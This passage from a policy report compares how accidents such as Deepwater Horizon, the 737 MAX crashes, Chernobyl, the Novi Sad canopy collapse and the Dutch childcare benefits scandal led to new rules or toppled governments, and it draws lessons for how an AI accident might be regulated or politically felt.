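- The 1990 act itself had given the government tools for dealing with a spill, and BP, the company in charge of the well, agreed to pay far more than its liability limit. Both made a new law look less urgent.
- Many people in Louisiana who had lost their fishing also had relatives working on the rigs, so the state's politicians attacked the suspension of drilling almost as fiercely as they attacked BP.
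- The parties had moved much further apart on environmental law by 2010.

Two cases can't show which of these mattered most. They do make it hard to believe that the amount of oil was decisive.

The 2010 spill may even have damaged a larger reform, the climate bill. Three weeks before the blowout, President Barack Obama had offered to open more of the coast to drilling, partly to win votes for the bill. Once oil was washing ashore, that offer became a liability with the bill's own supporters. The bill was already in trouble, but its fate still illustrates how an accident can break up a political bargain as well as force one.

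### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Boeing had fitted the aircraft with software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor was wrong, and the pilots tried to counteract the software but failed. Boeing had persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the pilots' manual need not mention MCAS.

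The first crash changed little. The FAA sent airlines a warning about the failure, while much of the early discussion was about the Indonesian airline's maintenance and pilots. In December 2018, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, with China first and the FAA among the last.

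Both crashes involved the same aircraft model, software and manufacturer. The first killed more people, but the second mattered more because it settled the cause. A careless airline could be blamed for the first crash, until another followed the same pattern within five months.

No reform bill was waiting when the first Boeing 737 MAX crashed. A law signed 24 days earlier, on 5 October 2018, had instead encouraged the FAA to delegate more of the work of certifying aircraft to manufacturers' own employees. The transport department's inspector general had criticised the FAA's supervision of that system for years, but hardly anyone in power was pressing for a new law. Congress passed one only after an 18-month investigation by a House committee and constant lobbying by families of the dead. The committee faulted both Boeing's concealment and the FAA's oversight.

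Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash, as part of a large spending bill. The act required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS to the FAA, and required the FAA to approve the individual employees who certified aircraft on its behalf. It also made it an offence for managers to put undue pressure on those employees. Because the FAA shared the blame, much of the act sets out how the agency must do its job, rather than simply giving it more power.

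The act kept delegation because the FAA had far too few engineers to do the work itself. Congress later waived the act's December 2022 deadline for certifying planes without a modern cockpit alert system when two versions of the MAX were going to miss it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, and the FAA limited Boeing's production. In September 2025 the agency let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new planes.

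The same arrangement is common in AI, where developers do most of the testing and governments have few people who could repeat it. If a model that passed its maker's tests caused a disaster, an official who relied on those tests would be in much the same position as the FAA.

### Germany's nuclear exit

An accident can also lead to rules that do more harm than good. The usual example is Germany's response to the Fukushima disaster in Japan, where a tsunami flooded a nuclear plant on 11 March 2011 and three reactors melted down. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut for three months, and they never reopened. On 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close all the others by the end of 2022. The government kept the last three running until April 2023 because of the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

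Germany passed its nuclear phase-out law less than four months after the Fukushima accident, a faster response than any of the American laws, and once again the plan was an old one. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power gradually. Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, against strong opposition, only months before Fukushima. After the accident, parliament restored a policy that most of the opposition and much of the public had never abandoned. Britain and France kept their reactors.

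The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of Germany's nuclear exit in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2022. They trained a statistical model on hourly power plant records to predict when each plant runs, then used it to estimate what would have happened if the closed reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The economists put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. The $12 billion figure still in circulation comes from an earlier draft. They concluded that to justify the exit, policymakers would have to believe that nuclear accidents were far more likely or far more costly than the evidence suggests.

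Defenders of the exit, such as the energy economist Claudia Kemfert, reply, among other things, that Germany burned much less coal in 2023 than in 2010 because wind and solar power grew by more than nuclear power shrank. That is true, but it does not rebut the estimate, which compares Germany with a hypothetical Germany that had the same renewables and kept its reactors.

A better reply is that wind and solar might have received less money and political support if the reactors had stayed open. In that case, the model overstates how much keeping the reactors would have reduced coal use, because slower growth in wind and solar would have kept some coal plants running. This is possible, but the timing counts against it. The government set its target of 35% renewable electricity by 2020 in the autumn of 2010, in the same plan that extended the reactors' lives, and kept the target after Fukushima.

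The remaining reply is that nuclear risk should not be weighed against other risks at all. An ethics commission that Merkel appointed reported in May 2011 that its members disagreed on this. Some thought that a harm with no clear limit in space or time should be ruled out, however unlikely. Others were willing to weigh the risks and thought that safer alternatives existed. No estimate of deaths from coal smoke will change the first group's view. For anyone who accepts weighing the risks, the cost estimate is strong evidence that closing reactors before coal plants was a mistake, even if closing the reactors eventually was not.

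### Comparing the famous accidents with quieter ones

The fullest comparison of such cases is *Policy Shock* (2017), a book on how rich democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, by Balleisen, Bennear and their two co-editors, starts from the common observation that crises lead to regulation. The responses the book describes range from gestures that hide inaction, through new incentives and disclosure, to reorganised agencies and tighter standards. The cases in this section vary in a similar way. Bhopal led to disclosure in the United States, Deepwater Horizon mainly to a reorganisation, and Three Mile Island to tighter standards.

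The book includes cases where the response was weak, so it avoids the crudest form of selection on the outcome, but some selection remains. In their *Introduction*, Balleisen and colleagues describe inquiries and debates that mostly begin once people agree that an event is a crisis. An accident that never reached that point would be unlikely to appear in such a book. The table therefore compares four of the famous accidents with quieter ones from the same industries.

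| Accident that changed the rules | Quieter accident | What they had in common | A difference that may have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Dinitrophenol, a slimming drug of the 1930s | A new, little-tested drug that killed people legally | Dinitrophenol's victims died or went blind one by one, over years |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, 1966 | A partial meltdown that hurt nobody | No mass departure, little news coverage and hardly any anti-nuclear movement |
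| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Ixtoc I well in Mexican waters, 1979 | A huge spill that fouled an American coast | A foreign state company owned the well |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | DC-10 near Paris, 1974 | 346 deaths and a design fault that the maker knew about | One crash instead of two |

The DC-10 is the most instructive case. In 1972 its cargo door blew open in flight over Ontario, and an engineer warned in writing that the fault would eventually destroy a plane. The head of the FAA accepted an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of issuing a binding order. Two years later, another DC-10 crashed near Paris after its cargo door failed, killing as many people as the two MAX crashes combined. The FAA then ordered changes to the aircraft, but Congress did not rewrite the law on certification.

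So an ignored warning was not enough in 1974, although ignored warnings also preceded the famous accidents. At Three Mile Island, the same type of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and engineers' memos about it had led to no action. Union Carbide's own inspectors had listed hazards at Bhopal in 1982. Published studies had shown that diethylene glycol was poisonous. These warnings gave reformers excellent material, but because the famous cases were selected for their outcome, such warnings may be just as common before accidents that did not lead to reform.

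Severity is no better an explanation. Three Mile Island killed nobody, and the larger of the two American oil spills led to the weaker law. The famous cases seem to differ from the quiet ones because the harm was sudden and had a cause that people could understand. The dinitrophenol deaths are the clearest evidence, because Campbell named them in 1937 when he asked for a new law. The drug was regulated by the same agency under the same act, and years of scattered deaths had not led Congress to pass the reform bill already before it.

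Another common factor is a proposal that was ready before the accident, as with the drug law, the right-to-know law, the Oil Pollution Act and Germany's nuclear exit. The 737 MAX case and the new-drug section of the 1938 law, which Congress added after the deaths, are exceptions. Both suggest that reformers can write a rule after an accident if officials or investigators keep attention on the subject for long enough. A ready proposal is not always enough, since some proposals nearly always exist. The oil-spill bill had been available for 14 years and had not passed, despite several large spills in that time.

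The American statutes all passed within 8 to 22 months of the accidents, which also looks like a pattern. This may partly reflect how people tell these stories, since they more readily link a law to an accident from the year before than to one from six years earlier, as with the chemical-safety provisions of 1990.

How long a reform lasted depended more on its form than on the size of the accident. The statutes of 1938, 1986 and 1990 are still in force, and repealing them would have required a majority in both chambers of Congress. A later administration could loosen the Deepwater Horizon drilling rules without Congress. INPO did not depend on a statute or an administration, and it has survived since 1979 because its members still fear each other's accidents. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, it also became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators. The accident led to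 new international treaties within months.

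## Accidents that threatened or brought down governments

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 led governments to adopt two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months. It also damaged the Soviet authorities' credibility, which never recovered. Most of the later accidents in this section had more effect on who held office than on the rules.

### Chernobyl's two treaties

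Soviet officials did not warn other countries about the Chernobyl accident, and no treaty required them to. On 28 April 1986, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about it. Soviet television broadcast a brief announcement that evening, after the fallout had already crossed several borders.

Governments closed that gap through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency's staff included nuclear engineers and people who knew how to draft treaties. Experts met in Vienna that summer, and member states adopted two conventions on 26 September. One requires countries to promptly report any accident whose radiation might cross a border, and the other sets out how countries request and provide help. The drafters could work from voluntary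 guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, as Kingdon would have predicted.

Chatham House attributes the agreement partly to the IAEA and partly to a threat to life that crossed borders. It also argues that a crisis is more likely to lead to lasting international rules if it harms all the major powers equally. Chernobyl fits that argument poorly, because the United States signed both conventions even though the accident did little harm there.

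The two conventions were easy to sign, though, because neither set rules for building or running reactors. Countries didn't adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies mainly on them reviewing each other's reports. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, which has the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

### Whether Chernobyl brought down the Soviet Union

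At home, the authorities waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat, and they let the May Day parade in Kyiv go ahead. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May. The Politburo sacked several senior nuclear officials in July, but no top politician lost office. Newspapers published detailed maps of the contamination only in 1989, when many people learned that they had been living on contaminated land for three years.

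Twenty years after the accident, Gorbachev wrote that Chernobyl, even more than his own reforms, was "perhaps the real cause" of the Soviet collapse in 1991. The historian Serhii Plokhy's *Chernobyl: History of a Tragedy* (2018) offers some support, tracing how anger about the accident fed the independence movements in Ukraine and Lithuania. Criticising a reactor was safer than criticising rule from Moscow. The political scientist Jane Dawson argued in *Eco-nationalism* (1996) that anti-nuclear protest in several republics was largely a substitute for nationalism, since it faded once independence looked achievable. Ukraine's parliament banned new reactors in 1990 and lifted the ban in 1993.

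Other accounts give Chernobyl a smaller role in the Soviet collapse. In *Collapse of an Empire*, Yegor Gaidar, an economist who ran Russia's first post-Soviet reforms, mainly blamed the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s, which left the state unable to pay for imported grain. Vladislav Zubok's *Collapse* (2021) mainly blames Gorbachev's economic and political decisions. Gorbachev had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that began with the accident rather than with his own decisions.

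Comparing the republics gives a rough test of whether the accident was the main cause. If it was, the most contaminated republic should have been among the keenest to leave. Belarus received more of the fallout than any other republic, yet about 83% of its voters chose to preserve the Union in a March 1991 referendum. Georgia and Armenia, which received far less, refused to hold the vote. This comparison would miss any damage Chernobyl did to Moscow's credibility in all the republics at once. But Gorbachev's claim fits the pattern much less well than the view that the accident sped up a collapse that had other causes.

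### Two prime ministers gone within a week

On 30 October 2015, fireworks at a concert ignited soundproofing foam in Colectiv, a nightclub in Bucharest. The fire killed 64 people, many of whom died later in hospital. The club was a private business, but it had a permit from the district town hall despite having no fire-safety authorisation. Protesters concluded that somebody had taken a bribe, and "corruption kills" became their slogan. Romania's prime minister, Victor Ponta, resigned five days after the fire. Prosecutors had already charged him with forgery and money laundering, but a court later acquitted him.

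Within days, the government gave inspectors stronger powers to close venues that had no fire authorisation. A cabinet of technocrats took over. Protesters had blamed corruption for the fire, and journalists at a sports newspaper later exposed corruption in Romanian hospitals, which were using heavily diluted disinfectant. The technocrats' health minister resigned. Ponta's Social Democrats still won the next election, in December 2016, with about 45% of the vote.

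A warehouse at Beirut's port exploded on 4 August 2020. It had held about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate for nearly six years. The blast killed more than 200 people and made some 300,000 homeless. Customs officials had written to judges several times asking for permission to get rid of the cargo, and security officials had warned the president and prime minister about two weeks before the explosion. Protesters blamed the corruption and negligence of the whole political class, and some put up mock gallows in the city centre. The prime minister, Hassan Diab, also blamed corruption when he resigned six days after the explosion.

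Diab's resignation changed little. He stayed on as caretaker for 13 months while the parties argued over a successor. A court removed the first investigating judge after two former ministers he had charged complained about him. Both men were re-elected to parliament in 2022. By this report's grades, a government fell, but the people the protesters blamed mostly kept their power.

### Novi Sad and the end of Vučić's rule

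The collapse in Serbia killed far fewer people but had a much larger effect. At 11:52 on 1 November 2024, a concrete canopy fell on people outside the railway station in Novi Sad. Fourteen died that day and two more died later in hospital. Oslobođenje's *Dvije godine od pada nadstrešnice u Novom Sadu, suđenje još nije počelo* (2026), a Bosnian newspaper article, recounts that the station had officially reopened that July after a renovation led by Chinese contractors. The state railway company immediately said the renovation had not touched the canopy, and President Aleksandar Vučić told the public the same that evening.

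Prosecutors disagreed and alleged in their indictment that corrosion had weakened a critical joint, and that elements builders had added to the canopy overloaded it. An independent group of experts went further and blamed corruption, skipped procedures and an informal chain of command that ran from the offices of the country's leaders.

Construction minister Goran Vesić resigned within four days, but the protests grew. Students occupied their faculties, and one of their first demands was that the government publish all the documents on the renovation. Prime Minister Miloš Vučević resigned on 28 January 2025, 88 days after the collapse and shortly after men with baseball bats attacked a group of students. He had been mayor of Novi Sad when the renovation began.

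Vučić, who held the real power, stayed. The students began to demand an early election in 2025, and he delayed it for as long as he could, according to Džihić's *The 2026 Parliamentary Elections in Serbia* (2026). The law barred him from a third term as president. ABC News' *Serbia sets presidential election for Dec. 27 after students won parliamentary vote* (2026) explains that he resigned in September 2026 to run for prime minister, and lost. His party had governed for 14 years when the students' list won 53% of the vote and 140 of the 250 seats on 25 October. Vučić's coalition won 103, according to The Citizen's *Serbia's students enter parliament after historic election* (2026).

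In early December, Vučić's old government was still in office while the students put together a cabinet. On 6 December they defended the delay by pointing out that the constitution allows 90 days, according to *«Студенческий список» объяснил задержку формирования нового кабмина Сербии* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. Xinhua's *Serbia's student-led list names presidential candidate* (2026) reports that the students have nominated Radomir Saicic, a chemistry professor, for the presidential election on 27 December.

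The courts have acted more slowly than the voters. A court in Novi Sad dropped the case against Vesić, but an appeal court later put him back among the accused, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Potvrđena optužnica za pad nadstrešnice u Novom Sadu*. Two years after the canopy collapse, prosecutors had three proceedings under way and no trial had begun.

The canopy collapse started the protest movement and gave it its cause, but the election result also depended on two years of organising and on the police violence that the protests provoked. Vučić would have had to leave office by 2027 anyway, and Serbs had protested against him in large numbers before. But his party won the December 2023 election comfortably, so many voters changed their minds in less than three years. Euronews' *Serbia's students enter parliament after historic vote ousted Vučić* (2026) presents the landslide as the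 result of protests that the collapse had set off. Džihić also credits the opposition parties, which agreed not to stand and so did not split the vote.

### Two governments that outlasted the first anger

The ferry *Sewol* capsized off South Korea on 16 April 2014 carrying too much cargo, much of it badly secured. Of the 304 people who died, about 250 were pupils from one school. Many had obeyed an instruction to stay in their cabins while the captain escaped. The prime minister, Chung Hong-won, offered his resignation after 11 days. Both of President Park Geun-hye's nominees to succeed him withdrew, so in June she kept him on. Her party won 11 of 15 seats in the by-elections that July. She abolished the coast guard, which had bungled the rescue, and the next government restored it in 2017.

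The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Park in March 2017, after months of huge protests, because she had let a friend, Choi Soon-sil, interfere in state business and had helped her extract money from companies. The *Sewol* disaster was not a legal ground for her removal, though people often list her among the leaders whom an accident brought down. Parliament's impeachment motion had also accused her of failing to protect the lives of the ferry's passengers, but the court held that it could not judge in an impeachment whether she had done her job diligently on the day of the sinking. Two of the eight justices added that she had breached her duty, though not gravely enough to justify removing her.

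Families bereaved by the *Sewol* sinking marched at the protests, and people were still asking what Park had been doing for seven hours while the ferry sank. The Choi scandal gave them a new reason to think she had been hiding something. The evidence against her in the scandal was strong enough that she probably would not have survived it even without the ferry disaster, though it's hard to be sure.

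Late on 28 February 2023, a passenger train collided head-on with a freight train at Tempi, Greece, killing 57 people. A stationmaster had sent the passenger train down the wrong track, and a remote control system that might have detected the mistake was years overdue. The transport minister, Kostas Karamanlis, resigned the next day, and large protests and strikes followed. Less than four months later, the governing party, New Democracy, won a general election with 40.6% of the vote, and Karamanlis kept his seat in parliament.

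In January 2025 Greek media published recordings that suggested some passengers had survived the impact and then struggled to breathe in the fire. Families accused the government of covering up what the freight train had been carrying. The authorities had cleared the site and spread gravel over it within days of the crash, so investigators had lost evidence that could have settled the question. The largest protests came on the second anniversary of the crash, when hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated. The government survived a vote of no confidence a week later.

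The case has continued to cause trouble for individual politicians. In September 2026, judges were hearing the case against 36 defendants (Euronews, *Τραγωδία στα Τέμπη*, 2026). That month, former deputy minister Christos Triantopoulos dropped his re-election bid after being referred to a special court over the work at the site (Simits, *New Democracy MP drops re-election bid after Tempi Special Court referral*, 2026). New Democracy held steady at 30% in an October poll (News.gr, *Δημοσκόπηση Mega*, 2026). That is well below its 2023 result, but the party has had other scandals since, including one over farm subsidies.

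### Proof of something people already believed

Protesters in Bucharest, Beirut and Novi Sad blamed corruption before investigators had established a cause. Most Romanians already thought that officials sold permits, and most Lebanese thought that their leaders neglected everything except their own interests. Corruption of this kind usually has no visible victims, but after a fire or a collapse the public sees the names and photographs of the dead, and a familiar complaint becomes an accusation of killing people.

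This explains why the technical cause mattered so little to the politics. Both a corroded joint and a bribed inspector could be to blame, so people who believed in the bribe did not need to know about the joint. It also means an accident can do much less political damage when it does not match an existing suspicion. Two mass shootings in May 2023 killed nearly 20 Serbs, more than the canopy did, and led to months of protest against Vučić. His party still won the election that December, probably in part because the shootings had obvious culprits outside the government.

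Governments are in a worse position because the state also investigates the accident. Police and prosecutors, who usually investigate people outside the government, were investigating ministers or the officials who had signed the papers, and the government held most of the documents. Every delay looked like a cover-up, whether it was one or not. Even an innocent government would have trouble clearing itself, because people would distrust its evidence. Vučić's statement about the canopy did him particular harm because anyone with photographs of the building work could check it.

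Suspicion of a cover-up can also keep an accident politically dangerous for years. Birkland expects attention to fade after a focusing event, and pressure for new laws usually does. But the crash at Tempi shows that anger over concealment can persist. A new recording or leaked file can restart the protests long after a minister thinks the danger has passed, even if the government has won an election in the meantime.

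### Death tolls, economic crises and weak governments

Several simpler explanations deserve a test. The table compares the five accidents after Chernobyl.

| Accident | Deaths | Deaths per million inhabitants | First resignations | What happened to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colectiv, 2015 | 64 | 3.2 | Prime minister after 5 days | Fell, but the main governing party won the next election |
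| Beirut, 2020 | Over 200 | Over 30 | Prime minister after 6 days | Fell, but the same parties stayed dominant |
| Novi Sad, 2024 | 16 | 2.4 | Minister within 4 days, prime minister after 88 | Lost an election after 723 days |
| *Sewol*, 2014 | 304 | 6.0 | Prime minister offered after 11 days, but stayed | President removed after three years, on other grounds |
| Tempi, 2023 | 57 | 5.5 | Minister after 1 day | Won an election within four months |

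The death toll does not explain the differences. The accident that killed the fewest people, even in proportion to the population, brought down the longest-serving government. Quiroz Flores and Smith found that very deadly disasters shorten democratic leaders' time in office. Five well-known cases can't overturn that finding, but they show that a large death toll is neither necessary nor sufficient to bring down a government.

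Economic crisis explains the political fallout in Beirut better than in the other cases. Lebanon had defaulted on its debt five months before the explosion, its currency had lost most of its value, and mass protests had already driven out Diab's predecessor. People whose savings were trapped in the banks had good reason to be angry before the explosion. But the economies of Romania, Serbia and South Korea were growing at a healthy rate at the time of their accidents.

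Political weakness seems to explain how quickly a government falls better than it explains whether it falls. Ponta had lost a presidential election, was facing trial and no longer led his own party, which could drop him with little damage to itself. Diab had no party at all, and several of his ministers had already quit. Park and Vučić were stronger and had fixed terms, so their prime ministers offered to resign instead. Greece's government, a single party with a secure majority, survived. If so, a quick resignation often means that the person was expendable. The slow fall in Serbia changed who governed far more than either of the quick ones did.

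Voters also need someone else to vote for. Greece's main opposition party, Syriza, had governed from 2015 to 2019, while the contract for the rail safety system fell behind schedule. It could not easily present itself as a better alternative, and it won only 17.8% of the vote in June 2023. Serbia's students had never governed, so nobody could blame them for past failures in office. But a clean record isn't enough to win votes. Maria Karystianou, who lost her daughter at Tempi and became the best-known voice of the families, founded a party, and one poll in October 2026 showed it failing to enter parliament, according to topontiki.gr's *Καρυστιανού για δημοσκόπηση που δείχνει την «Ελπίδα» εκτός Βουλής* (2026).

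All five accidents are famous, which again raises the problem of selection on the outcome. In a less famous case, a nightclub in Kočani, North Macedonia, burned down in March 2025 after fireworks ignited the ceiling, killing about as many people as the Colectiv fire. Its licence was also fraudulent, and the authorities suspected bribery. People protested against corruption there too, but the government survived, and its party did well in local elections that autumn. The government had been in office for only nine months, and officials had issued the licence under its predecessor. People in both countries believed that corruption kills, but Romanians blamed those in power, while North Macedonians mainly blamed the previous government.

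### An accident at a private AI company

An accident can threaten a government even when a private company is running the operation. Private companies ran the Colectiv nightclub, the *Sewol* and, in Tepco's case, the Fukushima plant. Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, left office within six months of the Fukushima accident. The meltdown was only part of the reason, because Kan was already unpopular and rivals in his own party wanted him gone. But a parliamentary inquiry later blamed collusion between Tepco, the regulators and the government, and ties like these let anger at a company spread to the state.

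The collapse of the Morandi motorway bridge in Genoa in August 2018 killed 43 people but left Italy's ministers politically stronger. The state had been responsible for supervising the bridge, but these ministers, in office for less than three months, had not. They immediately blamed Autostrade, the private company that operated the bridge, and promised to take away its concession. At the state funeral, the crowd applauded them and jeered politicians from the party that had governed before. A group led by a state lender eventually bought the company.

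Whether an accident at an AI company would threaten a government depends largely on whether the public can trace it to an official's decision. Nightclubs and ferries need permits, so after a disaster there is a record of who approved them. In most countries, no official has to approve an AI model before its release, so the public would have to blame a minister for failing to act. Responsibility for inaction is harder to prove and easier to spread among many politicians. A veto comes closest to a permit because it records one official's decision. If a model caused a disaster that a bill like California's SB 1047 might have prevented, the public would know which governor had vetoed it.

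After an AI accident, people would first suspect the company of a cover-up, not the state, because the company would hold the logs. Ministers could benefit from this by seizing the records and publishing them. They would lose that advantage if they repeated the company's account and it turned out to be false, as the Serbian president did with the railway company's story about the canopy. Secrecy would be a particular risk if the army or the intelligence agencies also used the system, because the government would have its own reasons to withhold the logs.

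Many people already think that technology companies have too much influence over politicians. An AI accident would do more to confirm that belief in a country whose government had taken the companies' donations, exempted them from rules or promoted their products than in one whose new government had campaigned against them. Long-serving governments would therefore have more reason to worry than new ones, whatever their policy on AI.

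Many AI accidents would also lack the kind of victims who kept these cases going. Students in Serbia stood in silence for one minute per person killed, and the families from the *Sewol* and Tempi campaigned for years. Thousands of customers who each lost a little money to a faulty model are unlikely to do anything similar. Scattered victims can bring down a government when the state itself harmed them, as in 2021, when the Dutch cabinet resigned over false accusations of benefit fraud. If a private company caused the harm, they would be more likely to go to court.

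## Failures of automated systems in government, markets and computer networks

The Dutch cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021 over harm that letters from the tax office had caused for more than a decade. Software had helped choose which families officials investigated, so the case is a closer precedent for an AI accident than a fire or a train crash is. The other systems in this section were mostly much simpler than modern AI, and people made many of the worst decisions.

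### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on the lowest incomes. It pays in advance and works out the correct amount later, so parents may have to return some of the money. Because the poorest families receive the most, they risk the largest repayments.

The law on repayment had no hardship clause to let officials make exceptions when a rule had cruel results. *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), an inquiry report by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, reports that the Council of State recommended such a clause in 2004. The cabinet refused because it wanted the benefits office to run like a machine.

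The law did not explicitly require parents to lose the whole benefit over a small mistake. In 2009 the tax office asked the state's lawyer whether it could cancel the benefit of parents who had not paid their own share of the costs. He called this strict reading of the law arguable, but he advised officials to judge each case individually and saw room to reduce the benefit in proportion. The tax office chose the strict reading anyway. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it for years, and officials extended it to errors such as a missing signature.

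Suppose a poor family's childcare costs €15,000 a year. The state pays 96%, or €14,400, but the parents pay only €300 of the remaining €600. If the benefit were proportional to what was actually spent, they would be entitled to 96% of €14,700, or €14,112, and would have to repay €288. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to repay the full €14,400.

Many parents could not get an affordable payment plan either. If officials blamed a debt on "intent or gross negligence", the parents had to repay all of it in 24 equal instalments, which would be €600 a month in this example. Officials applied that label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The government later checked a sample of these cases and judged the label unjustified in 94% of them. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax office automatically gave the label to supposed fraudsters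 who owed more than €3,000, just to clear a backlog of requests.

The Dutch benefits office began scoring applications for risk in 2013, after news broke that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect benefits. The office got €25 million for extra checks, which it had to earn back every year by preventing unjustified payments. Its "risk classification model" was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application points on several dozen indicators and added them up. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials, who could not see the reasons for the score. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator raised the scores of applicants who weren't Dutch.

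The score influenced whom officials checked, and the all-or-nothing rule turned whatever they found into a ruinous debt. Childcare benefit had so many conditions that a hostile enough official would probably have found a mistake in most families' paperwork.

By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims. People with low incomes or an immigrant background were heavily over-represented. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whom the tax office told to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Penalties mounted to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. The article reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) puts the number at over 1,600. Neither figure measures how many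 removals the debts caused.

### Years of denial and a painless resignation

Ministers received warnings about huge repayment demands from 2012 onwards but treated each as a separate case. In one case, officials had stopped the benefits of a few hundred families who used the same childcare agency, although investigators found no fraud at the agency. Officials assumed, without evidence, that 80% of parents in such groups were in the wrong.

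In March 2017 a legal specialist at the benefits office wrote a memo recommending compensation for those families, but managers rejected the advice. That August the national ombudsman published a damning report. Less than a month later the junior finance minister, Eric Wiebes, told parliament that there was no sign of unnecessary harm, an answer he later called idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, considered the case an isolated one until 2019, when questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed how weak the evidence against the parents was. Snel resigned that December. Parliament did not get the full memo until the inquiry read parts of it aloud at a hearing in November 2020.

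The denial lasted partly because nobody was responsible for the whole problem. The finance ministry collected the debts and the social affairs ministry made the policy, so each could blame the other. The court rulings also reassured officials that they were acting lawfully.

The Tweede Kamer inquiry's report in December 2020 blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned four weeks later, but an election was already due on 17 March, and ministers stayed on as caretakers. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won that election with 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before. The same parties formed the next government, again under Rutte, as OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* points out.

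So many parties shared the blame that voters had few untainted alternatives. The Labour leader, Lodewijk Asscher, who had been social affairs minister during the worst years, stepped down the day before the cabinet did. Pieter Omtzigt, an MP who had helped expose the scandal, founded a party that won 20 seats in 2023 and lost them all two years later.

The most important legal changes came before the cabinet resigned. The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019, the cabinet introduced proportional repayment that December, and parliament added a hardship clause in 2020. Press coverage and questions from MPs were enough to change the most damaging rule more than a year before the resignation.

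Changes to the use of algorithms came later and were weaker. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful use of nationality data, in effect a payment from one part of the state to another. In 2023 the authority set up a unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. The government promised a compulsory public register of the algorithms that public bodies use, but continued with a bill to let agencies pool more data for detecting crime. A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow".

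The government has also made the opposite mistake of compensating parents who were not victims. It promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. Because it assumed its records of letters were incomplete, it believed parents who said they had never received one. NL Times' *20000 parents wrongly compensated victims benefits scandal sources say* (2026) reports sources' estimate that 20,000 parents were wrongly compensated, which the ministry did not explicitly deny.

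### How much of the harm the algorithm did

Amnesty International investigated the algorithm in detail and called it a "small but important" part of the Dutch child benefit scandal. News reports are often less careful and blame the algorithm alone, as NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) does. The table separates the main causes.

| Cause | Who was responsible | Effect on families |
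|---|---|---|
| No hardship clause, 2005 | Cabinet and parliament | Officials had no general power to spare anyone |
| All-or-nothing repayment, from 2009 | Tax office, with the courts' approval | A small mistake cost a whole year's benefit |
| Risk model, from 2013 | Tax office | Officials checked some people more than others, partly by nationality |
| Suspending benefits for whole groups | Senior tax officials | Innocent parents lost their income before anyone examined their case |
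| "Intent or gross negligence" label | Tax office | Parents could not repay at a rate they could afford |

The repayment rules mainly determined how much financial harm families suffered, and the model affected which families suffered it. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the tax office would still have ruined many families if it had picked them at random, though fewer would have been foreign citizens. Proportional repayment would have left the biased model's discrimination in place, but a typical mistake might have cost a few hundred euros. Nobody can calculate how much each contributed, because the 2020 inquiry's remit did not include risk profiles and teams of officials chose many of the families without using the model.

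The University of Antwerp published a summary of the case arguing that automation magnifies the flaws of any process it is added to. That is a fair lesson, but the summary also states that the law barred officials from considering proportionality. The parliamentary inquiry found that the law did not explicitly bar this, so the officials' choice to read it strictly matters more.

A later Dutch case helps show the political effects of a discriminatory algorithm without such a repayment rule. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a simple points system that the student finance agency used between 2012 and 2023 to decide whose grants to check. The system contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European background. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation, but no minister resigned over it.

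### Robodebt and the false average

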